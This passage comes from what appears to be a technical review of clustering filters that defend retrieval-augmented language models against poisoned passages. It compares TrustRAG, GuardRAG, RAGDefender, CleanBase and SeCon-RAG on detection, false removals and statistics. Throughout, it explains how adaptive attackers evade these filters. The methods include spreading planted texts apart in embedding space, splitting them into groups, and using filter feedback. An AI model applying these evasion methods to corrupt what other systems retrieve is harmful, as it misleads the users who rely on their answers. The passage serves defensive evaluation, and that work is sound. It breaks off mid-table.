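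The harder constraint is probably that the texts must all support the same false answer. Ordinary black-box PoisonedRAG texts on HotpotQA have a cosine of about 0.94 with each other. If each also has a cosine of 0.80 with the question, a·b is 0.83, and the attacker would have to lower it to 0.32 while keeping the same answer. This is geometrically possible, but we can't determine from the geometry whether such texts would still be convincing.

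Benign passages give some idea of how much texts with the same answer can differ. In the Macungie case, four benign passages point to Lehigh County, and their nearest-neighbor distances range from 0.31 to 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.41 for the five poisoned passages. Despite their wider range, the benign passages were still in the cluster that GuardRAG removed.

An attacker doesn't always need distances above 0.702, because GuardRAG's threshold is usually lower. It was 0.486 in the Schmeichel case. An attacker can also avoid detection by CleanBase while leaving some pairs of texts linked, as long as no three texts are all linked to each other. Five texts have ten possible links, and up to six can remain without forming such a triangle, so the attacker only has to break the right four.

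### Varied texts against TrustRAG

Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning, logic and style of planted texts but didn't fit them to TrustRAG's encoder or thresholds. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions with the Mistral Nemo model and both stages of TrustRAG. The ordinary texts leave out the question, as in most of the paper's tests.

| Texts planted per question | Ordinary texts | Varied texts |
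|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 8% |
| 4 | 2% | 9% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 1% |

With both stages running, the ASR for varied texts never exceeds 9%, so the system as a whole coped with this kind of variety. But because the second stage can reject false texts that clustering missed, the results don't show how much clustering contributed.

With two or more texts, varying them raised the ASR every time, which is consistent with clustering catching fewer of them. With one text, the ASR fell from 11% to 1%. Weaker clustering can't explain this drop, because a single text has no other poisoned texts to differ from. Each varied text may have been less convincing, easier for the model to reject, or harder to retrieve.

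### An attacker who knows RAGDefender's strategy

Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how RAGDefender works and changes the texts accordingly. They used MS MARCO with two poisoned passages for every benign one. The table gives the ASR with RAGDefender and, where reported, with two defenses that don't rely on clustering.

| Change to the texts | RAGDefender | RobustRAG | Discern-and-Answer |
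|---|---|---|---|
| Lower similarity to each other | 15% | not given | not given |
| Altered positions in embedding space | 5% | 76% | 42% |
| Synonyms | 12% | 73% | 41% |
| Paraphrases with new sentence structures | 8% | 79% | 38% |
| A mix of these strategies | 13% | 80% | 45% |

The paper doesn't make clear how the attack in the second row differs from the one in the first. Without a defense, the texts with lower similarity succeeded on 97% of questions. Against RAGDefender, ordinary texts at the same ratio had an ASR of 4% to 10%, depending on the language model. Varying the texts therefore helped the attacker slightly at most, and mixing the strategies did no better than lowering similarity alone.

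These results are encouraging for RAGDefender, but Kim and colleagues don't report how far apart the varied texts were. The benign passages on MS MARCO differ so much from each other that poisoned texts could be much further apart and still stand out. If the poisoned texts' average cosine similarity fell from 0.976 to 0.60, it would still be almost twice the benign average of 0.309.

The geometry also leaves the attacker less room to vary the texts in this test. At this ratio there are ten poisoned texts for five benign passages, and the average of a·b over all pairs of ten texts can't fall below −1/9. The poisoned texts could be as unlike each other as the benign passages are only if their cosine with the question were at most about 0.61. Benign passages that answered the question directly would be more alike, so poisoned texts could blend in more easily.

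Replacing words with synonyms may have failed because RAGDefender also counts keywords. Kim and colleagues suggest that poisoned texts must keep their key terms to stay relevant, as a text about the capital of France can hardly avoid the word "France". This part of the protection comes from shared words, so we can learn little from it about how well geometry alone would work.

### Several groups with different false answers

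In another test, Kim and colleagues had the attacker plant several groups of texts, each with its own false answer. One group might name London as the capital of France, another New York and a third Seoul. On Natural Questions, with ten poisoned passages for every benign one, the attack succeeded 18% of the time with RAGDefender and 99% of the time without a defense.

RAGDefender is well suited to detecting this attack because it scores individual passages rather than choosing one cluster, so the members of several tight groups can all score highly. The attack also keeps the texts in each group very similar, which is the pattern the filter detects. The attack therefore doesn't test what happens when texts that give the same false answer lie far apart.

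The 18% is higher than the 5% RAGDefender achieved against ordinary texts on the same question set, but that test used six poisoned passages per benign one instead of ten. The increase may come from the additional poisoned passages rather than the different answers.

### Why the three-and-two split was a mild test

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker splits five poisoned texts into groups of three and two, with different content in each group. In the other, the attacker uses feedback from GuardRAG to choose texts. The table compares both attacks with ordinary black-box texts on HotpotQA, using Llama-2-13B.

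| Poisoned texts | Poison removal rate | ASR, no defense | ASR with GuardRAG | Accuracy with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 77% | 6% | 88% |
| Split into three and two | 99% | 76% | 6% | 88% |
| Chosen with feedback | 72% | 77% | 23% | 64% |

The split made almost no difference, but this is weaker evidence for GuardRAG than it appears, because the filter removes only one cluster per question, and that cluster must contain at least three passages. If the two groups had stayed separate, GuardRAG could have removed the group of three but not the group of two, so it would have removed at most 60% of the passages.

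Suppose the retriever returned all five texts for every question, and the groups stayed separate for a share s of the questions. The average removal rate could then be no higher than

1 − 0.4s.

A rate of 99% means that s is at most 2.5%, so the groups must have merged into one cluster for at least 97.5% of the questions.

The retriever may not have returned all five texts every time, since Jiao and colleagues report only that at least three reached the top ten for every question. If the group of two was often missing, GuardRAG could have removed every retrieved poisoned passage without any merging. But the test would then be just as mild, because the filter would have only one group to remove.

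A real split might need little extra distance. Suppose texts in the same group are 0.35 apart, and the smallest nearest-neighbor distance among the benign passages is 0.65. Moving the two groups apart doesn't change any poisoned text's nearest-neighbor distance, because each has a close neighbor in its own group. If the largest gap runs from 0.35 to 0.65, the threshold is 0.50.

| Distance between the two groups | Resulting poisoned clusters | Poisoned passages removed |
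|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | One cluster of five | 5 of 5 |
| 0.60 | One of three and one of two | 3 of 5 |

At a distance of 0.60, the groups would still be closer together than benign passages on HotpotQA, which are 0.649 apart on average, so the split doesn't have to be extreme. After filtering, two of the seven remaining passages would be poisoned, but this test doesn't show how often two would be enough to change the answer.

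The 99% removal rate shows that GuardRAG can handle texts that differ somewhat in content while remaining close in embedding space, but not that it can handle two groups of texts that its own encoder places far apart.

### Attackers who can use the filter's decisions

The second attack on GuardRAG is a more serious test because the attacker sees how the defense responds and chooses texts that are hard to group. The removal rate fell to 72%, and the ASR rose from 6% to 23%. At least three poisoned texts still reached the top ten for 93% of questions.

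An average of 72% could mean that a few poisoned texts survive on most questions, or that the filter fails completely on some questions and works normally on the rest. The ASR is compatible with the second pattern. If the filter failed on 28% of questions, where the attack succeeded at its undefended rate, the overall ASR would be about

0.28 × 77% + 0.72 × 6% = 26%,

which is close to the measured 23%. Results for individual questions would be needed to confirm this.

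Jin and colleagues make a similar comparison for CleanBase. Their black-box attacker knows the detection method but not its settings, and rewords the texts to make them less alike. Their white-box attacker knows the retriever and every detail of CleanBase, and uses its encoder to keep the texts near the question but far from each other. The table gives the share of poisoned passages that CleanBase missed, first for ordinary PoisonedRAG texts and then for varied ones.

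| Database | Black-box attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 9.6% → 41.4% | 72.6% → 100% |
| HotpotQA | 1.0% → 10.0% | 23.8% → 100% |
| FiQA | 4.4% → 31.6% | 38.2% → 96.0% |
| ArguAna | 6.0% → 4.6% | 0.2% → 92.8% |
| SciFact | 0.0% → 0.8% | 4.4% → 87.6% |
| FEVER | 13.0% → 33.2% | 66.0% → 100% |
| Average | 5.7% → 20.3% | 34.2% → 96.1% |

Rewording alone left most of the black-box texts detectable, and on SciFact it made almost no difference. The main text describes rewriting whole passages, but the appendix describes rewriting only the part that repeats the question. If the appendix is right, the test was milder than it sounds, because the false stories would have stayed the same and kept much of their similarity.

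CleanBase provided almost no protection against the white-box attacker. On HotpotQA, it caught none of the poisoned passages but removed 4% of the benign ones. The poisoned share of the search results rose from 87.4% to 88.6%.

In these tests, CleanBase and the retriever used the same encoder, so the attacker had to keep the texts near the question and far from each other in the same space. The results show that this was possible. CleanBase might be harder to evade if it had a secret encoder, because the attacker couldn't measure the distances it uses. But this would help only if texts that were far apart in one encoder's space were closer together in another's, which these tests don't measure.

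GuardRAG and CleanBase, the filters in the two papers that vary the attacker's knowledge, both did much worse when the attacker could use the filter itself. These comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between filters. Kim and colleagues give their attacker knowledge of RAGDefender's strategy, but they don't describe an attacker who repeatedly adjusts the texts in response to RAGDefender's decisions. They leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

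Most of this evidence comes from people testing their own defenses. In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report that their framework, which compares documents from several sources, remained effective against a stealthier attack they built to test it.

### Does evasion make the attack less successful?

Jin and colleagues argue that CleanBase remains useful even when attackers evade it, because varied texts succeed less often. They compare varied attacks on a system protected by CleanBase with ordinary attacks on an undefended system. On average, the varied attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) 32.7 points lower for the black-box attacker and 11.5 points lower for the white-box attacker.

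This comparison combines the effect of varying the texts with the effect of the filter, but the paper's other results make it possible to separate the two.

| Average ASR | Black-box attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts, no filter | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Varied texts, no filter | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Varied texts, CleanBase | 20.0% | 37.3% |

The black-box attacker lost 5.9 points by varying its texts and another 26.8 to the filter. The white-box attacker lost 10.1 points by varying its texts and only 1.4 to the filter. Nearly all of CleanBase's benefit against a fully informed attacker therefore comes from making the attacker use weaker texts.

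The black-box attack's average drop in ASR also comes mostly from one database, SciFact. The ASR there fell from 60% to 34%, while the average fall on the other five databases was less than two points. On HotpotQA and FEVER, the varied texts did slightly better than the ordinary ones. The SciFact result is uncertain because the same ordinary attack had an undefended ASR of 48% in the paper's main tests. The white-box ASR on SciFact differs even more, at 62% in the main tests and 37% in the adaptive ones. A different language model might explain these differences.

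An attacker who already faces CleanBase would compare ordinary and varied texts with the filter in place. In the main tests, ASR with CleanBase averaged 8.3% for ordinary black-box texts and 29.5% for ordinary white-box texts, both lower than the averages for varied texts. These averages are hard to compare because the undefended rates differ, but the rates for Natural Questions and HotpotQA are similar enough for a useful comparison.

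| ASR with CleanBase | Ordinary texts | Varied texts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, black-box | 12% | 52% |
| HotpotQA, black-box | 6% | 23% |
| Natural Questions, white-box | 73% | 57% |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 28% | 77% |

Varying the texts made the attack much more successful in three of the four cases. The exception is the white-box attack on Natural Questions, where CleanBase already missed most of the unvaried attack texts. The attacker therefore had little to gain from evasion, and varying the texts weakened the attack more than the added evasion helped it.

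Planting fewer texts can also work better than rewording them. On FiQA, reducing the number of black-box texts from five to two lowered the undefended ASR from 42% to 29%. CleanBase can't detect a group of two, so the ASR stayed at 29% with CleanBase in place. Against the same defense, five ordinary texts succeeded on 13% of questions and five reworded ones on 19%.

Other tests found that varying the texts reduced attack success little or not at all. Against an undefended system, GuardRAG's adaptive attacks succeeded 76% and 77% of the time, compared with 77% for ordinary texts. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately planned variety clearly weakens defenses with clustering filters but hardly changes success against an undefended system. The trade-off that Jin and colleagues call inherent therefore seems to depend on how the attacker varies the texts.

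### The cost in retrieval, persuasion and effort

Reduced retrieval is the best-measured drawback for attackers who vary their texts. When the white-box attacker spread the texts apart in embedding space to evade CleanBase, the poisoned share of the search results fell from 95.3% to 72.6% on average, and from 97.4% to 52.8% on Natural Questions. Rewording the texts lowered the share only from 95.9% to 94.6%. The attacker therefore seems to lose retrieval mainly by forcing the texts far apart, rather than by wording them differently.

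It is harder to measure how much less persuasive the varied texts are, because a lower ASR can also mean that the retriever returned fewer poisoned texts. CleanBase's black-box results come closest to separating the two effects. On SciFact, poisoned texts filled every place in the search results both before and after rewording, so the fall in ASR from 60% to 34% suggests that the reworded texts were less convincing. On HotpotQA, they filled more than 99% of the places both times, and the ASR changed only from 93% to 94%. The effect of rewording on persuasion may therefore depend on the kind of question. A direct test would give a language model either ordinary or varied poisoned texts, in equal numbers and with the same benign passages, and compare its answers.

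These tests count successful attacks but mostly don't measure the attacker's time or spending. Rewording with a language model probably takes little time or money, but fitting texts to a filter requires information that many attackers won't have. GuardRAG's encoder is public, for example, but its threshold for each question also depends on the benign passages the retriever returns. An attacker who can't read the database would have to guess those passages or test against a substitute database, and the published results don't show how much of the white-box advantage would remain.

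## How often do these filters remove honest passages?

When there is no attack, TrustRAG's clustering stage removes 12% to 33% of honest search results with its BGE encoder, depending on the question set, and GuardRAG removes 11%. GuardRAG's rate triples when several honest passages state the same fact in slightly different words. CleanBase flags only 1.8% of the honest passages in Natural Questions, but the database is so large that about 99 of every 100 flagged passages are honest.

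### Why honest passages cluster too

Honest passages can be very similar for ordinary reasons. Newspapers print the same news agency report with small edits, and websites mirror each other's pages. A manufacturer may reuse one manual for a range of products, changing only the model number and a few settings. Even writers who have never read each other's work use similar words for a simple fact, because there are few ways to say which county a town is in.

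Filters differ in which of these cases they can handle. GuardRAG's duplicate check removes only the extra copies of a mirrored page. Several newspapers' versions of an agency report might differ just enough to pass that check but still be close enough to form a cluster.

TrustRAG's word check protects honest passages that express one idea in different words, but it wouldn't protect mirrored pages, which share nearly all their wording and so would exceed both the similarity threshold and the word threshold. Zhou and colleagues don't describe removing duplicates first.

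### TrustRAG removes more when fewer passages are poisoned

The table shows the share of honest passages that TrustRAG's clustering stage removed with the BGE encoder, for different numbers of planted passages per question. The system retrieved five passages.

| Question set | 4 planted | 3 planted | 2 planted | 1 planted | None | None, without word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8% | 7% | 9% | 14% | 12% | 49% |
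| HotpotQA | 10% | 16% | 18% | 20% | 19% | 50% |
| MS MARCO | 12% | 27% | 31% | 34% | 33% | 52% |

On all three sets, the filter removes a larger share of honest passages when there is no attack than when there are several poisoned passages. This makes sense because the filter looks for a tight group, and the tightest group is usually the poisoned one if it exists and an honest one otherwise. False removal rates measured during an attack can therefore understate the rates in everyday use, when most questions have no poisoned passages.

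The filter removes honest passages most often on MS MARCO, perhaps because its passages come from web pages, where several sites often answer a common question in similar terms. The rate also depends on the encoder. On Natural Questions without an attack, the filter removed 15% of passages with SimCSE and 26% with BERT.

The effect on accuracy is smaller. Across three language models and three question sets, accuracy without an attack averaged 76.6% with no defense and 73.8% with the clustering stage alone. But many of these questions don't need retrieval, so removing some passages can't reduce accuracy on them much. GPT-4o answered 76% of Natural Questions correctly whether it used memory alone, all the retrieved passages, or only the passages left after filtering.

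RAGSentinel and the single-hop version of RAGDefender always remove something, so they also lose honest passages whenever there is no attack.

### Copies and paraphrases

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on three kinds of clean search results. The removal columns give the average number of passages out of ten removed per question.

| Search results | Removed as near-duplicates | Removed as a cluster | Total removed | Accuracy |
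|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.80 | 11.4% | 90% |
| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 2.22 | 0.50 | 27.2% | 90% |
| With paraphrases of correct passages | 0 | 3.56 | 35.6% | 72% |

The total includes near-duplicates, which are mostly harmless to remove. In ordinary results, clustering accounts for 8 of the 11.4 percentage points. It removes an average of 0.80 passages per question, and each removed cluster has at least three passages, so at most 27% of questions lost a cluster.

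Near-identical copies more than doubled the total number of passages removed without changing accuracy. The duplicate check made nearly all the additional removals, and it leaves one copy for the language model to read.

Paraphrases pass the duplicate check because they are less similar than copies, but they are still similar enough to cluster. GuardRAG removes every passage in a cluster it rejects, so the model may lose all the passages that state the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 18 points as a result. The average threshold barely changed, from 0.675 for ordinary results to 0.678 with paraphrases, so GuardRAG's per-query adjustment did not protect the paraphrases.

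The paper doesn't explain how Jiao and colleagues produced the paraphrases. If one language model wrote them all from the same prompt, they may be more alike than passages by independent writers, just as poisoned passages are. The 35.6% may therefore be higher than the rate for real sources that agree.

GuardRAG could keep one passage from each cluster it now removes, as it does with duplicates. This would preserve an honest fact, but after an attack it could also leave a poisoned passage in the results, and one poisoned passage is sometimes enough to change the answer.

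### How an apartment listing decided the Macungie case

In the Macungie case, GuardRAG removed the five poisoned passages and also four passages that named the correct county. The distances from each passage to its nearest neighbor show how this happened.

| Passages | Distance to nearest neighbor |
|---|---|
| Four honest passages that name Lehigh County | 0.311, 0.311, 0.533, 0.572 |
| Five poisoned passages that name Montgomery County | 0.348, 0.348, 0.361, 0.361, 0.413 |
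| Apartment listing | 0.822 |

The largest gap in the combined list is between 0.572 and 0.822. Its midpoint, 0.697, is just below the 0.702 limit at which the filter would have switched off, so the nine passages that name a county merge into one cluster.

The listing set the threshold, even though it doesn't help answer the question. Without the listing, the largest gap would have been between 0.413 and 0.533, and the threshold would have been 0.473. The honest passages at 0.533 and 0.572 would then have been too far from every other passage to join a cluster, so the filter would have kept at least two of the four.

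If the listing had been about 0.01 further from its nearest neighbor, the midpoint would have exceeded the limit, and the filter would have made the opposite error, letting all five poisoned passages reach the language model. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that an unrelated one will distort the threshold in this way.

The model still answered correctly with only the listing. GuardRAG's prompt instructs the model to reply "I don't know" if it can't find the answer in the passages, so the model got the answer right by ignoring this instruction. The same filtering error would probably lead to a wrong answer or no answer for a question about a private document. Accuracy on well-known facts can therefore remain high even when a filter removes all the evidence.

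### Why only one flag in a hundred is right

CleanBase's 1.8% false removal rate on Natural Questions sounds low, but it applies to 2,681,468 honest passages:

0.018 × 2,681,468 ≈ 48,000.

CleanBase caught about 452 of the 500 black-box poisoned passages that Jin and colleagues planted. The share of flags that were correct is therefore

452 / (452 + 48,000) ≈ 0.9%,

or roughly one in a hundred. Checking every flagged passage by hand, at one minute each, would take about 800 hours.

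The same calculation gives very different results for the other databases.

| Database | Honest passages flagged | Poisoned passages flagged, out of 500 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48,000 | 452 | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 209,000 | 495 | 0.2% |
| FEVER | 184,000 | 435 | 0.2% |
| FiQA | 460 | 478 | 51% |
| ArguAna | 95 | 470 | 83% |
| SciFact | 5 | 500 | 99% |

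Most of this variation comes from how common poisoned passages are. The 500 planted passages made up almost a tenth of the SciFact database but only 0.02% of the Natural Questions database, and in a database with none, every flag would be wrong. For half of the flags on Natural Questions to be correct, CleanBase would need a false removal rate of about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of its actual rate.

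Filters that examine search results also remove many more honest passages than poisoned ones when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker has targeted one question in every thousand, and GuardRAG removes all five poisoned passages for that question. Its clustering step removes an average of 0.80 honest passages per ordinary question, so over the thousand questions it would remove about 800 honest passages, or 160 for each poisoned passage.

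### Does redundancy make up for the losses?

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that CleanBase can remove many honest passages from a large database, but argue that this rarely affects answers because other passages usually contain the same information. To test this, they sampled up to 500 untargeted questions per database and ran them without an attack. A supporting passage is one that the dataset lists as containing the information needed for the answer.

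| Average over six databases | No defense | CleanBase | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one supporting passage retrieved | 66.0% | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Share of supporting passages retrieved | 53.9% | 53.6% | 44.5% |
| Similarity of the reply to a reference answer (cosine × 100) | 74.7 | 75.1 | 69.0 |

CleanBase caused almost no measurable loss in retrieval, but this test could hardly have detected one. On Natural Questions, the retriever found 48.4% of the supporting passages without a defense. Deleting 1.8% of the database at random would reduce that only to about 47.5%, even if no two passages contained the same information.

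TrustRAG caused much larger losses. On Natural Questions, the share of questions with a supporting passage fell from 52.2% to 39.4%, a loss of about a quarter. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on the same dataset, the filter removed only 12% to 15% of all clean passages with its two better encoders. The settings may have differed, but a cluster filter could well remove useful passages more often than other clean passages, because passages that answer the same question tend to resemble each other more than passages that only share its topic.

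Ordinary test questions might not depend on the deleted passages, so Jin and colleagues also ran a harder test. They pooled the honest passages that CleanBase or either of two other detectors had wrongly flagged, sampled up to 500 per database, and had GPT-4o-mini write a question about each one. With CleanBase, the retriever found the source passage for 85.0% of these questions on average, compared with 93.8% without a defense.

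| Database | Source passage found, no defense | Source passage found, CleanBase |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| HotpotQA | 96.4% | 90.0% |
| FiQA | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| ArguAna | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| SciFact | 100% | 78.3% |
| FEVER | 98.2% | 91.0% |

These figures don't show which databases have the most redundancy. The retriever can't find a passage that CleanBase has deleted, so the size of the drop depends largely on how many of the sampled passages CleanBase itself had wrongly flagged. On Natural Questions, another detector, PromptGuard, wrongly flagged 35.9% of the honest passages, so CleanBase could have contributed at most about 5% of the pool. The SciFact percentages fit a sample of only 23 questions, five of which lost their source.

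The replies stayed close to the reference answers, as they should have if other passages filled the gaps. Their average similarity was 82.8 with CleanBase and 83.4 without a defense. But a wrong answer can score high on similarity because it can share most of its wording with the right one. With PromptGuard, the retriever found only 10.3% of the source passages, yet the average similarity was still 73.8. If similarity fell at the same rate per lost passage, CleanBase's losses would lower it by about one point. The actual drop was 0.6, which is weak evidence that redundancy protected the answers.

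CleanBase deletes every passage in a clique, so copies within the clique can't replace each other. Redundancy therefore helps only if the same information also appears in a passage that CleanBase keeps. This is plausible for Wikipedia, where articles on related subjects often repeat a fact in different contexts.

Very similar passages are much less likely to be redundant in a manufacturer's database. If the manuals for three boilers are identical except for the recommended pressure, the three passages may form a clique even though each contains a fact found nowhere else. CleanBase would then delete all three settings. Contracts based on one template or leaflets for different doses of the same drug could cause the same problem. Jin and colleagues' defense of false removals would fail in these databases because it relies on the deleted passages being redundant.

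### Requiring two signs of poisoning

*SeCon-RAG*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, argues that aggressive filtering can remove relevant content when few passages are poisoned. TrustRAG's false removal rates above are consistent with this.

Its remedy is to remove a passage only if two separate checks flag it. The first check groups passages with K-means and flags those very close to the center of their group. The explanation and the algorithm both use this rule, although one printed formula reverses it.

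In the second check, a language model compares each passage's main claim, entities and relations with those of a few documents the researchers have verified, and flags passages that score poorly. The experiments used ten verified documents per question set.

Removing a passage only when both checks flag it should protect honest passages. If each check wrongly flagged 20% of honest passages and the errors were independent, both would flag only 4%. Detection would also be weaker, because two independent checks that each catch 90% of poisoned passages would both flag only 81%. The system therefore has a second stage, in which the language model rejects retrieved passages that conflict with the question, the other passages or information the model learned in training.

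An example in the paper suggests that the second check depends more on the model's existing knowledge than on comparing structures. The verified document is about a French aircraft that disappeared in 1927. One test passage correctly names Elvis Presley as the original singer of "Can't Help Falling in Love", and another credits Frank Sinatra with a famous recording of it. Neither has anything in common with the aircraft document, yet the model gives the first a score of 2 and the second a score of 8, where 10 means highly misleading. It must have used the tone of the passage or its own knowledge of the song. On a subject outside the model's knowledge, this check might not distinguish honest passages from poisoned ones.

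Without an attack, *SeCon-RAG* was more accurate than TrustRAG in 14 of 15 combinations of language model and question set, by 5.6 points on average. With Mistral on Natural Questions, for example, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 73% for TrustRAG. The exception was DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 86%, compared with 89% for TrustRAG.

Keeping more honest passages can't fully explain these gains, because the new system also beat the undefended one, which removes none, in all 15 combinations. With Mistral on MS MARCO, it reached 98%, compared with 84% without a defense. At least part of the improvement must come from removing unhelpful passages or from how the second stage uses the model's knowledge. The paper doesn't report how many honest passages either system removed, so it doesn't directly test its objection to TrustRAG.

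An ablation with Mistral compared the combined filter with each check alone. The table shows accuracy with one planted passage in a system that retrieves five.

| Filter | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering only | 78% | 70% | 82% |
| Meaning-based check only | 74% | 73% | 86% |
| Both required | 72.7% | 74.5% | 89.1% |

Requiring both checks gave the highest accuracy on two of the sets but the lowest on HotpotQA. In some tests with five planted passages, SeCon-RAG was also easier to attack than TrustRAG. On HotpotQA, attacks on SeCon-RAG succeeded 10.9% of the time with Llama and 8.0% with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 3.0% and 2.7% for TrustRAG. Removing fewer passages could cause this difference, although the two systems' second stages also differ.

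The meaning-based check is also much slower than a purely geometric filter. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, a batch took 1.06 minutes, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG. The published algorithm applies the language model to every document in the database, which would require millions of calls for Natural Questions. The reported times are too short for that, so the experiments probably checked a much smaller set of candidates.

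## Can the published detection rates be compared?

Detection rates can usually be compared within a paper but seldom between papers. The papers measure attack strength in different units, count successes by different rules, and often test only about 100 questions per set. RobustRAG, a defense that three of the papers tested against the same attack, got very different results in each. The best evidence therefore comes from researchers who ran several defenses, including other people's, in one setup.

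### One attack in three units

Zhou and colleagues measure attacks on TrustRAG by poison rate, the number of texts the attacker plants divided by the number of passages the system retrieves. Kim and colleagues use the ratio of poisoned to benign passages for RAGDefender. Jiao and colleagues report the number of poisoned passages among the ten that GuardRAG examines.

If the retriever returns every planted text, a poison rate of p equals a ratio of p/(1 − p).

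| Passages the filter examines | TrustRAG's poison rate | RAGDefender's ratio | GuardRAG's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 poisoned, 5 benign | 50% | 1 | 5 in a pool of 10 |
| 3 poisoned, 7 benign | 30% | 0.43 | 3 in a pool of 10 |
| 4 poisoned, 1 benign | 80% | 4 | 4 in a pool of 5 |
| 20 poisoned, 5 benign | 80% | 4 | 20 in a pool of 25 |

GuardRAG's main setting, in the first row, matches the weakest attack in RAGDefender's main tests and lies between two of TrustRAG's poison rates.

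Tests with the same proportion of poisoned passages can still differ in the task they set. TrustRAG's tests at 80% use four poisoned passages and one benign one. RAGDefender's tests on Natural Questions at a ratio of 4 are also 80% poisoned, but they use twenty poisoned passages and five benign ones. The poisoned passages therefore form six close pairs in TrustRAG's tests and 190 in RAGDefender's.

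TrustRAG's poison rate also counts texts that the retriever may never return. When the planted texts left out the question, five of them made up 99% of the search results on HotpotQA, but only 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS MARCO. So at a poison rate of 100%, fewer than two of the five retrieved passages may be poisoned.

TrustRAG's detection scores probably come from a different setup, in which the filter received every planted text. The published false removal rates are whole percentages at a poison rate of 80%, multiples of half a percentage point at 60%, and multiples of a third of a percentage point at 40%. Testing 100 questions with exactly one, two or three benign passages each, respectively, would produce this pattern. Detection scores and attack success rates with the same label may therefore come from different search results.

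### Equal scores can hide different errors

Zhou and colleagues measure detection with F1, which depends on the proportion of passages that are poisoned as well as on the filter. Suppose a filter removes 95% of poisoned passages and 10% of benign ones. Its F1 is 96 when four of five passages are poisoned, but 81 when one of five is.

When most passages are poisoned, F1 also barely reflects false removals. On Natural Questions at a ratio of 4, Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender detected 94% of the poisoned passages and estimated an average of 21.4 when there were 20. RAGDefender removes as many passages as it estimates are poisoned, so it must have removed about 18.8 poisoned passages and 2.6 of the five benign ones, a false removal rate of about 52%. Four of those five benign passages don't contain the answer, though, so the losses may do little harm.

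These figures give RAGDefender an F1 of 90.8. With the BGE encoder, TrustRAG had the same F1 on that question set at the equivalent poison rate, but it removed only 8% of the benign passages.

The same conversion gives GuardRAG an F1 of 97 on Natural Questions and 93 on MS MARCO against the black-box attack, with half the passages poisoned. TrustRAG scored 90 and 73 on the same datasets at a poison rate of 40%, and 97 and 84 at 60%. GuardRAG may therefore be better on MS MARCO, but it had ten passages to work with while TrustRAG had five, and the papers used different encoders.

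Even the word "precision" has two meanings. When used to calculate F1, precision is the share of removed passages that were poisoned, so higher is better. Jin and colleagues, who designed CleanBase, use the word for the share of search results that are poisoned, so lower is better.

### When does an attack count as successful?

Jiao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, as do Kim and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also require the correct answer to be absent. Jin and colleagues have a language model judge the reply, because phrase matching works poorly on long or reworded replies. They tell the model to accept small differences in wording and ignore irrelevant additions.

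The question about Kasper Schmeichel's father shows how the rules differ. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper" and the attacker's is "World's Best Defender". The table gives the likely verdicts on two invented replies.

| Reply | Phrase appears | Phrase appears and correct answer is absent | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "World's Best Goalkeeper, not World's Best Defender" | Success | Failure | Failure |
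| "The best defender in the world" | Failure | Failure | Success |

Under the stricter phrase rule, the attack success rate (ASR) can't exceed the share of replies that lack the correct answer. When GuardRAG was tested with GPT-5 against POISONCRAFT on Natural Questions, 99% of replies contained the correct answer, so the rule would lower its ASR from 13% to at most 1%.

### What 100 questions can show

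GuardRAG had an ASR of 0% on Natural Questions with several language models. A true rate of 3.6% would still produce no successes in 100 questions 2.5% of the time, so a standard 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.6%. GuardRAG's 23% ASR against its strongest adaptive attack is compatible with a true rate of roughly 16% to 32%. CleanBase's 0% against GASLITEing seems to come from only 20 questions per database, so the true rate on each could be as high as 17%.

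Small differences between filters are even harder to establish. If one filter had a true attack success rate of 2% and another 6%, a test would need about 370 questions per filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer might be enough if researchers tested both filters on the same questions, because they could then look only at the questions where the outcomes differed. But this requires results for individual questions, and the papers mostly publish totals.

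Running the same questions again reduces the effect of chance in the model's replies, but not the effect of which questions the researchers happened to choose. Jiao and colleagues average three runs, and Kim and colleagues use ten random seeds. If every question had the same outcome in every run, three runs would contain no more information than one. Treating the three runs as 300 separate questions would misleadingly shrink the interval around 23% to between 19% and 28%.

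Every ASR that GuardRAG reports for a single language model is a whole percentage, whereas averages of three differing runs would often end in a third or two-thirds. The runs may have been nearly identical, or the researchers may have rounded the averages.

An attacker's five passages for one question resemble each other, so a filter will often catch or miss them together. This makes detection rates less certain than they would be if each outcome were independent. CleanBase missed 9.6% of 500 black-box passages on Natural Questions. The true miss rate would plausibly be between 7% and 13% if the 500 outcomes were independent, but between 5% and 17% if CleanBase always caught or missed all five passages for a question together.

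### The same rival with different results

Few designers of cluster filters tested theirs against another. The main comparisons for GuardRAG and RAGDefender leave out TrustRAG, the best-known cluster filter, although Jiao and colleagues discuss it as related work. Kim and colleagues tested K-means only as a replacement for one component of RAGDefender. TrustRAG's baselines were RobustRAG, InstructRAG and Astute RAG, none of which filters by clustering.

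The table shows why the filters can't be ranked by how far each one beats RobustRAG, which all three papers include. Every row uses GPT-4o, Natural Questions and PoisonedRAG, and the poisoned share is calculated assuming that the retriever returns every planted text.

| Tests of RobustRAG in the paper on | Poisoned share | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 40% | 36% | 32% |
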